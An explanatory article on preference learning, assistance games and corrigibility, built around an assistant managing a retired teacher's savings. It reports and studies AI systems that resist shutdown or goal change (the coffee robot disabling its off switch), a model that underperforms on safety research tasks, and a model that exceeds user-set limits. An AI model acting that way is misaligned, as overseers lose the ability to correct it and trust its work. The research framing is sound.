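# Can a learning AI come to know human preferences near-perfectly, and would that undermine oversight?

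## Preferences, assistance games and human oversight

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how machines can work out what people want from what they say and do. Some AI safety researchers hope to base human control of AI systems on it. They propose systems that try to do what a person wants, start out unsure what that is, and accept correction because the person may know better. The proposals leave open what happens once a system has learned nearly everything about what the person wants.

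Suppose an AI assistant has managed a retired teacher's diary, post and savings for twelve years and predicts almost every choice she makes. It calculates that she would be better off, by her own standards, with her savings in a different fund. It starts to move them, and she tells it to stop. If the calculation is right, stopping makes her worse off. The assistant might still have reason to stop, because the calculation could be wrong and her objection is a sign of that. It might also have a reason that does not depend on the calculation, such as a rule in its design that her word is final. Researchers disagree about whether the chance of error is enough reason to stop by itself, and for how long.

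### Preferences, utility functions and beliefs

In this field, a person's preferences are how they rank possible outcomes, all things considered. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the researcher most closely associated with the approach. His paper *If We Succeed* (2022) describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The teacher's preferences therefore include how much risk she would take with her house for a larger income, and how she weighs her own comfort against what her grandchildren inherit.

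A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if maximising the probability-weighted average of these numbers. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

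Suppose one candidate utility function assigns 60 to the teacher's present fund and, for the new fund, 80 if it does well and 0 if it fails. If the new fund has a nine in ten chance of success, its expected utility is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, so a person with that utility function would want to switch. A more cautious person might assign −200 to failure. The new fund's expected utility is then 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 52, which is below 60, so that person would want to keep the present fund.

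The assistant cannot look up which function is hers, so it assigns a probability to each candidate. If it gives the bolder function 70% and the cautious one 30%, switching is worth 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 52 = 66. That is more than the 60 for not switching, so an assistant that acts only on its average moves the money, despite a 30% chance that she would not want it to. Evidence about her shifts the probabilities. Once one function reaches 99%, the assistant is nearly certain what she wants, but it can be right only if her true utility function was among the candidates.

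### Why a fixed goal is a reason to avoid shutdown

Oversight is people's ability to watch, correct, retrain or shut down an AI system. Shutdown is the crudest of these and gets the most attention. In *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in Quanta Magazine, Russell calls shutdown the core of the control problem because people who can switch a machine off may also be able to control it in other ways.

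The difficulty comes from what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. In his lecture slides, Russell describes a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot reasons that "I can't fetch the coffee if I'm dead", and concludes that it must disable its off switch. It doesn't need a survival instinct to conclude this, because staying on is a step towards getting the coffee, like finding the cups.

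The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximises some utility function U. The agent can usually achieve a higher U by continuing to maximise it, so it has an incentive to keep its goal. Discovering that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*, doesn't change this incentive, because the agent judges the proposed change by U, and by U the change is bad. The agent can therefore understand perfectly well what people wanted and still resist them.

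*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the argument more exact. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone presses it. The theorem's assumptions include that the agent's preferences are transitive and that its ranking of any two options does not depend on what other options are available. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself, which its owners do not want either.

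Researchers dispute how far this applies to real systems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the broader claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but doubts that it predicts much, since without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot say which of its options brings more power. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent may not do what would serve a given goal, because agents have several goals and do not always sacrifice the rest to one. These are good objections to sweeping forecasts, but they are weaker against the coffee robot, which has one goal and gets nothing if it stops. They also suggest a possible solution, since a robot that also cared about obeying its owner might give up the coffee.

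### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues called the desired property corrigibility. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. Researchers still work from this paper, and Nayebi (2026), for example, takes a definition of corrigibility from its conditions for a shutdown button.

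Corrigibility and oversight are easy to confuse. People can oversee a system that is not corrigible as long as it is too weak to stop them, which is how programmers fix bugs in ordinary software. Soares and colleagues were concerned with systems capable enough to disable the shutdown code or persuade their programmers not to use it.

The definition doesn't specify why a system behaves this way. It might do so because it is uncertain about its own utility function, but Soares and colleagues doubted from the start that such uncertainty would be enough. They imagine a system whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The designers assume that they can express their dissatisfaction if anything goes wrong. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would be expected to resist anyone who tried to stop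 it from drugging people. Its uncertainty about the details wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the instructions for resolving that uncertainty.

### Assistance games and Russell's three principles

Russell's answer to the coffee robot is to take away the fixed goal. *Human Compatible* lists three principles for designers, which Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats. In paraphrase:

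1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

Russell uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, inaction, requests, commands, permissions, and even the things people make and the institutions they live under. When the teacher says "stop", that is also behaviour, so it is evidence about what she wants.

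The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the same reward, determined by the person's reward function. The person knows that function from the start, while the robot knows only how probable each possible function is. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's actions, so the robot can revise its belief as the game continues. The robot's objective never changes, so it should learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

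Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is a best joint strategy that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. If an assistant follows such a strategy, the person's past objections affect what it does only by changing its belief, so even twelve years of being told "stop" leave it with no separate habit of stopping.

This is why the words "at the start" in the second principle matter. Russell points out that when no further evidence can arrive, an uncertain objective is equivalent to a definite one, the average over the possibilities, which the machine can maximise. The standard model is the special case in which people have specified the objective completely and correctly. Uncertainty changes behaviour when there is still something to find out. In the off-switch game, a small model in which a person can turn the assistant off, this uncertainty can give the assistant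 a reason to let them. Critics reply that an assistant with nothing more worth learning no longer has that reason, a problem called fully updated deference.

Developers of current chatbots mostly use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards responses that score well. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that this rewards deception, because raters can be fooled, and that training for a high score on a single reply discourages the model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so a misleading answer that pleases the person earns no extra reward.

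For years researchers could solve only small assistance games, with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the computer game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. A simulated player working alone finished about 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the player finished about 80% with about 158. Human players rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human partner. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high, and the player broke a single block. The assistant used this correction as information about the plan, inferring the right height and removing the other extra blocks. A harder test would be whether it lets the player switch it off when it believes it should carry on.

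Assistance games are still some way from use in ordinary products. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) told safety researchers that nobody should throw away their chatbot for an assistance-game system yet. Theoretical work continues on very small cases, such as the block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), where the person has one of two shapes in mind.

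### Predicting, acting and accepting correction

People arguing about whether an AI "knows what we want" often conflate three questions: whether the system can predict people's preferences, whether it acts on what it has learned, and whether it still accepts correction. A system may do one of these without doing the others.

The agent that knows its programmers intended U\* but keeps maximising U predicts their preferences well without acting on them. Russell sees a related danger in language models, which learn by imitating people and may adopt human goals as their own instead of helping people reach theirs. His example in the 2024 talk is chatbots that tried to persuade people to marry them. There is also recent evidence of a model performing below its ability. OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research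 Tasks*, found that on matched coding tasks Astra completed about 16% of the hidden marking items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, saw no evidence of a strategy and thought the model probably found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Whatever the motive, a test of Astra's abilities would not have revealed that it completed less of the work when it was described as safety research.

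Competent systems don't always accept correction, and systems that accept it aren't always competent. A simple program shuts down at the press of a button and knows nothing about anyone's preferences. Conversely, GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and sometimes carried on without asking permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI dropped the model's planned release in September 2026. The teacher's assistant predicts her well and tries to act for her benefit, but it still might not stop when she tells it to.

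### Two meanings of "near-perfect"

A claim that an assistant knows someone's preferences near-perfectly can mean that its predictions are right on average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) formally defines the usual measure for reward models, accuracy, as the share of pairs of options that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. The claim can also mean that the assistant loses little by acting on its estimate instead of the person's true preferences. This loss is what matters for oversight, and high accuracy does not guarantee that it is small.

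Suppose the assistant scores 1,000 investments for the teacher. It gets 999 exactly right but places the worst one above all the others. It ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly but still buys the worst investment. An assistant that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one it has overestimated, and searching more options gives it more chances to find one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

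Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the results of optimising for it. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies of it. More accurate copies generally led to better results, but copies of similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. The rank correlation between accuracy and results, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.75 when the system picked the best-scoring of several responses and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, which optimises harder. Because the standard was another reward model rather than human preferences, and the label errors were random, these figures are weak evidence of how close the relationship is for real people, whose mistakes tend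 to follow patterns.

An inaccurate estimate of someone's preferences can also be harmless. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either one. Its owner values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The mixed batch is always worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips when its average estimate of θ is above 5/9. If it estimates 0.6 and the true value is 0.9, the owner loses nothing, because paperclips are still the right choice. If the true value is 0.5, the estimate is closer, but the paperclips are worth only 45, which is 5 less than the mixed batch.

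The assistant's accuracy figure comes from twelve years of decisions the teacher faced in ordinary life, so it is much weaker evidence about a fund the assistant found by searching through thousands she would never have looked at.

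## How an assistant learns preferences from evidence

The assistant repeated the same cycle thousands of times over those twelve years. It began with a prior, which is the probability it gave each candidate utility function before seeing any evidence, and a choice model, which is an assumption about how someone with a given utility function behaves. It observed what the teacher did, updated its probabilities using Bayes' rule, acted on the result, and then used her reaction as the next observation.

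The prior can draw on evidence too. In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Rohin Shah points out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves long before a robot arrives. The robot can infer a good deal about their preferences from that arrangement, especially what it should leave alone, which people tend to forget to mention. If it acted on this estimate alone, it would hardly change anything, because the existing arrangement would score very well. Shah therefore suggests using the estimate as a prior and updating it as the person acts and speaks.

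### Noisily rational choice

The simplest choice model has people always picking the option they like best. With that model, a single slip by the teacher would permanently rule out her true utility function. Most researchers assume instead that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often and make costly mistakes less often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the usual formula. The probability that a person with utility function u chooses option c is

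P(c) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options the person had. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person gets within a certain distance of the best option on average, and otherwise assuming as little as possible.

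Suppose the teacher visits her grandchildren by train or by coach. The assistant considers two hypotheses, that the train is worth one unit of utility more to her or that the coach is, and starts at 50% for each. With β = 1, she picks the option she prefers 73% of the time under either hypothesis.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each. If she takes the train, that ratio is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.72. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are easier to work with because each train journey adds 1 and each coach journey subtracts 1. After one train journey the assistant is 73% sure that she prefers the train, after two 88%, and after three 95%. A coach journey then takes it back to 88%.

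If she does prefer the train, the log-odds rise by 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 per journey on average. Being 99.9% sure means odds of 999 to 1, or log-odds of 6.9, so the assistant needs about 15 journeys, typically 11 by train and 4 by coach. About one assistant in 1,100 would, by chance, become 99.9% sure of the wrong hypothesis first, which is roughly the error rate expected at 99.9% confidence.

Weaker preferences take many more choices to learn. If the gap between train and coach is a tenth of a unit, her choices are nearly random and the assistant needs about 1,400 of them. With a gap of three units, it needs three or four. A mistake about a small gap does little harm each time, but the harm can add up if the assistant makes the same decision thousands of times. The calculation assumes that each journey is a separate decision. If she bought ten coach tickets at once because they were on offer,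 the assistant should count that as one choice.

Her mistakes are useful to the assistant because if she never took the coach, it would learn that she prefers the train, but not by how much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by varying how rational a robot expected a simulated person to be. The robot did best when it assumed the person was moderately rational. When it expected nearly random behaviour, it learned nothing from what the person did. When it expected near-perfect behaviour, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path.

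### When the belief converges on the truth

With a finite list of candidates, the probability of the true utility function approaches 100% as evidence accumulates if three conditions hold:

1. The prior gives the true utility function some probability above zero. Bayes' rule works by multiplication, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there. A candidate that starts low only takes longer. If the assistant had given the train hypothesis 10% at first, it would have needed about 20 journeys instead of 15.
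2. The choice model is right. People may, for example, still be finding out what they like, and *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found in simulations that an assistant that ignores this can leave them worse off than no assistant at all.
3. The evidence tells the candidates apart. If two utility functions give the same probability to everything she might do, the odds between them never move, and some pairs of functions are like this for any amount of behaviour.

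The conditions guarantee what the assistant will eventually believe, but not that the calculation is feasible. Jeon and colleagues note that exact updating is often intractable, so researchers use approximations or keep only the best-fitting reward function. Keeping only one function discards the assistant's uncertainty, which Russell's proposal relies on.

### Speech, corrections and other evidence

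Choices between two options are only one source of evidence. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions into Jeon and colleagues' framework. That framework requires the assistant to know what else the person could have done, and what each of those options would mean for its own behaviour.

A robot can learn about a person's preferences from whether they use its off switch. If the person switches it off, the robot has evidence that they prefer it to stop and stay still rather than finish what it had started. It should then stop and also avoid the same mistake next time. Similarly, the robot treats an instruction such as "don't go over the water" as a choice among things the person could have said, each of which fits some set of routes.

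The alternatives a person had also determine how much the assistant learns from their choice. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If the person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one around the rug, the robot learns about the rug and nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates a route, the robot learns about both, because the person could have gone somewhere else. But an assistant often has to guess what the alternatives were, and a wrong guess can mislead it. If the teacher took the coach because the trains were on strike, an assistant that didn't know about the strike would draw the wrong conclusion.

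### The formal definition of an assistance game

So far the teacher has simply lived her life while the assistant watched. An assistance game also covers what each of them does because the other is there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game; *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains that researchers changed the name because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory. The game has these parts:

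- S, the possible states of the world;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the person and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when they take those actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, each of which picks out one candidate reward function;
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive if the true parameter is θ;
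- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and parameter;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. A policy is a rule for what to do after any history of play. The best pair of policies maximises the expected sum of rewards, with the second reward multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on.

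Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding this pair is equivalent to solving a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state of the world, which is still very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that reduces the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person already has all the information. The method also does not require the person to be perfectly rational.

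*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. The person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees the person's action and the resulting reward but never the preference itself. In the long run, the person and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists expect to be false. Progress towards the 63% can also be slow, since halving the average shortfall may take 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and assistant agree on a code beforehand. These are worst-case results, and many games are easier. The guarantees also require that the person's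 preferences do not depend on what happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits to learning when preferences do depend on it, which is a serious restriction for an assistant that has organised someone's life for twelve years.

### Teaching

Much of this framework already existed. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees the state of the world and the person's actions but not their goal, such as the dish they are cooking or the computer folder they are looking for. The assistant starts by assuming that the person is close to rational, then learns their habits. Fern and colleagues also studied a simplified version in which help never does harm and the person always accepts useful help. They showed that, in this version, an assistant that doesn't plan ahead does nearly as well as one that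 knows the goal. Its expected number of missed chances to help is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of the initial uncertainty in bits. With 1,000 equally likely folders, that limit is about ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main change was to treat the person as a player in a game with the assistant. Fern and colleagues had treated the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits, so the person never acted in order to inform the assistant. In an assistance game, the person has a reason to do so, because a better-informed assistant gets them more reward.

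The paperclip example shows how strong that reason can be. The robot watches its owner make two items before it makes its own batch. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot then infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 to her (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

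Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both good areas. The robot did better on its own after the teaching demonstration.

A robot that doesn't expect a person to teach it can draw the wrong conclusion from what they do. In the block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, one shape needs the next block at the side, while the other needs a block at the side and another on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape, the robot gives it a probability of 30%, and the person puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational builder would always do this for the first shape and would do it half the time for the second, so the robot's belief in the first shape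 rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it builds that one. Putting a block on top instead would also be evidence for the second shape, so the person can't prevent the mistake. A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so it correctly infers the first shape from a single block at the side.

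Some alignment researchers are wary of this because it depends on whether the person means to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that such a robot responds more strongly to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if it wrongly assumes they mean to teach. That argument is reasonable when someone is deliberately guiding a robot, but less convincing for the teacher, who mostly takes the train to get somewhere.

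### Learning and acting together

Many systems, including chatbots trained with a reward model, first learn what people want and then act on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compare these systems with an assistant that uses a single policy for both learning and acting, so it can decide when to learn as well as what to do.

In one example, a robot is baking a pie for someone who is too busy to answer questions. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, so it makes the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she is free. In another example, the robot doesn't know what she wants done with wormy apples, and it asks only if it finds worms. A system that had to finish learning before it started cooking would need to ask about the worms in advance or guess.

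Good behaviour under uncertainty can also mean keeping options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models an assistant that will learn the true reward function later. Its best policy until then balances the reward it expects now against its ability to do well under whichever function turns out to be true.

How well an assistant helps also depends on how it chooses actions when it is unsure of the person's goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two methods in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. The first takes the action that is best on average across the person's possible goals, weighted by how likely each goal is. The second picks one goal at random, with probabilities set by the assistant's beliefs, and follows the best plan for it. When the quickest route to the most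 likely goal would have made another goal unreachable, the first method kept both within reach and the second was less safe. But an assistant using the first method also acts confidently when its beliefs are wrong. In the one problem of this kind where the assistant misjudged the goal, the first method failed, while the second sometimes helped.

### When a rational learner stops asking

Questions take up the teacher's time, and waiting for an answer delays whatever she needs done. A rational assistant asks only if it expects the value of the information to outweigh the lost time and the delay.

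In the savings example, switching without asking has an expected value of 66, given a 70% chance that the teacher is the bolder type (72) and a 30% chance that she is the cautious type (52). Staying in the present fund is worth 60. If the assistant asks first and she answers accurately, it switches only if she is the bolder type, and the expected value is 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 60 = 68.4. Asking therefore adds 2.4 compared with switching without asking.

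As the assistant learns more, the same question loses value. At 99% confidence, it is worth only 0.08. If the burden of asking her is equivalent to 0.1, the assistant should stop asking once it passes 98.75%, even though it is still uncertain. A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the assistant does. The assistant can still learn without asking, because the teacher goes on making choices and each one shifts the assistant's belief.

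The assistant should keep asking for longer when the stakes are higher or it has more time. Rohin Shah has applied this reasoning to a hypothetical superintelligent assistant with billions of years ahead of it. If value builds up evenly over time, spending a thousand of those years to learn the answer to one yes-or-no question loses at most a millionth of the total value. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than a one in a million chance that the answer would double the total. Shah expects such a system to go on learning for a very long time and to end up with the right reward function, provided that its assumptions about people are correct.

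The calculation depends heavily on how much the system discounts future rewards, and just as much on the time available. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a thousand-year delay reduces a reward to about 1/23,000 of its value today. An assistant with an expected twenty years left to serve the teacher could justify a delay of only about ten minutes for the same one-in-a-million chance.

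## What behaviour cannot reveal about preferences

Researchers call a utility function identifiable from some kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would single it out. The teacher's behaviour alone never singles out her utility function, however long the assistant watches her. Some of the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect what the assistant should do, but a wrong guess about the rest could lead the assistant to work against her.

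### Differences that have no effect

Doubling every number in the teacher's utility function, or adding 100 to each, changes none of her preferences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial. An assistant that also has to estimate β, her reliability, cannot tell doubled utilities from a doubled β, but it doesn't need to, because her ranking of the options is the same either way.

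Other changes to a reward function are harder to spot. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the ones that various kinds of data cannot detect. One of them, potential shaping, adds bonuses that cancel along every path. It assigns a number Φ to each state and replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

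R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 10 at the railway station and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. The teacher now gets an extra 9 for arriving at the station and loses 10 when she leaves it one step later. Discounting reduces that later loss to 9, so the two cancel and she has no new reason to go to the station or avoid it. An assistant that learned the altered function would make the same plans as one with the original, in any environment.

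Skalse and colleagues also give a general test, under which an ambiguity matters if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the task at hand. Most kinds of data are enough to find the best behaviour in the environment they came from, but perfectly consistent comparisons between outcomes are not. In the savings example, the bolder and the cautious utility functions both rank a successful new fund first, the present fund second and a failed new fund last. They differ only on whether a nine in ten chance of success is good enough, which the ranking does not show. Noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, because the teacher's mistakes, like her occasional coach journeys, show how strong her preferences are, but only if the assistant has the right formula for those mistakes.

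### When the assistant acts somewhere new

Some ambiguities are harmless until circumstances change. Suppose the assistant has only seen the teacher choose among funds with a nine in ten chance of success. One candidate, the bolder function, assigns 80 to success and 0 to failure. A second assigns 70 to success and 90 to failure. Both give these funds an expected value of 72, so they predict the same choices. Now suppose she is offered a fund with an even chance of success. It is worth 40 by the first function and 80 by the second, while her present fund is worth 60, so an assistant using the first function would leave her money where it is and one using the second would move it.

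Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is very general. If the probabilities in the new environment differ from those in the old one, then whatever expected rewards we choose for the assistant's actions, some reward function produces them and still fits all the old data. The proof relies on rewards depending on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. Anyone would reject the second function, since nobody hopes for a fund to fail, but they would be using their knowledge of people rather than her choices.

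Observing her in several environments can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first work out how much of the reward function remains undetermined after observing behaviour in a single environment. They assume a person who looks ahead and chooses by an exponential formula much like the one for noisily rational choice. With 100 situations and three actions in each, the reward function consists of 300 numbers, one for each action in each situation. The probabilities of the three actions in a situation add up to 1, so complete knowledge of her behaviour provides only 200 independent numbers. The missing 100 correspond to how much she values being in each situation, including what she expects to follow from it.

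The gap exists because a choice depends on both what someone enjoys now and what they expect later. If the teacher always takes the early train, she may like the quiet carriage or she may want to arrive before lunch. A new timetable under which the early train arrives after lunch would help to distinguish these reasons. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour in two environments, or under two different discount rates, is enough to recover the reward function up to an added constant, provided they differ in the right ways. If they differ only slightly, small errors in estimating her behaviour can become large errors in the reward function. Amin and Singh describe a more powerful learner that can observe someone in any environment it chooses, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The teacher's assistant can learn only from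 the changes that happen to occur in her life.

Human impatience weakens these results. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30. No fixed discount rate produces both choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such behaviour generally isn't enough to identify even the best course of action, let alone the reward function.

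### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

All of these results assume that the assistant knows how the teacher's preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a utility function and a planner, which turns the utility function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and blind spots. They also simplify the assistant's task by supposing that it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Further observation can't teach it anything, so it only has to split the behaviour into the utility function and the planner.

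Suppose the teacher plays chess with her eight-year-old grandson and keeps losing. In one position she has a move that wins, a move that draws and a move that loses, and she plays the losing one. If she wants to win, the moves are worth 1, 0 and −1 to her, and she has picked the worst. If she wants to lose, they are worth −1, 0 and 1, and she has picked the best. A perfectly anti-rational player who wants to win would make the same move as a perfectly rational player who wants to lose, in this position and every other.

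Real players are neither, but the construction works for any planner. Let R be the teacher's true utility function and p her true planner, complete with a habit of overlooking threats to her queen. Now define a planner −p that reverses whatever utility function it receives and then does what p would do:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Give this planner the reversed utility function, and the two reversals cancel:

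(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Her behaviour therefore fits a woman who wants to win and plays imperfectly, but it fits equally well a woman who wants to lose and plans as if she wanted to win. An assistant that accepted the first explanation would coach her, while one that accepted the second would help her lose. More games, or games against other opponents, can't show which is right, because both explanations predict the same moves in every situation. A new timetable could reveal why she took the early train only because Cao and colleagues had already assumed how she plans.

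Armstrong and Mindermann point out that her behaviour fits every utility function, not only the true one and its opposite, because any function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces her behaviour anyway. They then apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about learning from corrupted rewards. It implies that, whatever the assistant does, her behaviour is compatible with some utility function under which the assistant loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

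### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. They identify three absurd pairs that do well on this measure:

- a person with no preferences, whose planner produces the observed behaviour anyway;
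- a person who gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises the reward of the present step;
- the second person with both parts reversed.

A few extra lines can turn the shortest program for a planner and utility function that fit the behaviour into a program for any of the absurd pairs. The added lines apply the planner to the utility function, which yields the behaviour, and then convert that behaviour into the absurd pair. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the true pair adds even less code, since it takes only two minus signs.

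Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call that a bias, but would call paying more for better chocolate a preference. A complete description of someone's planner has to distinguish biases from preferences in every case and state how strong each bias is, and these judgements vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person.

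This part of the argument is a conjecture. One objection is that the true pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if brains contain something like goals and a way of pursuing them. The argument also resembles a bad one about physics. A "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens need be only slightly longer than the shortest description of those events, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. The objection does not apply to the reversed pair, because a true pair and its reverse are almost equally simple however complicated people are. Confusing these two would also be an assistant's most harmful mistake.

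### Adding assumptions about people

People routinely judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and their judgements often agree. As Armstrong and Mindermann recognise, people must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observed behaviour and simplicity alone. Designers could give an assistant some of the same assumptions, which may be far shorter than a description of anyone's values. For example, the general assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want takes one sentence to state, and it rules out the anti-rational chess player.

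That sentence doesn't determine whether the teacher plays badly or lets her grandson win, since a fairly sensible person could do either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less technical version of the argument, raises a similar question about a chess program that holds on to its bishops. The program might value bishops for their own sake, or be playing to win with code that overrates them.

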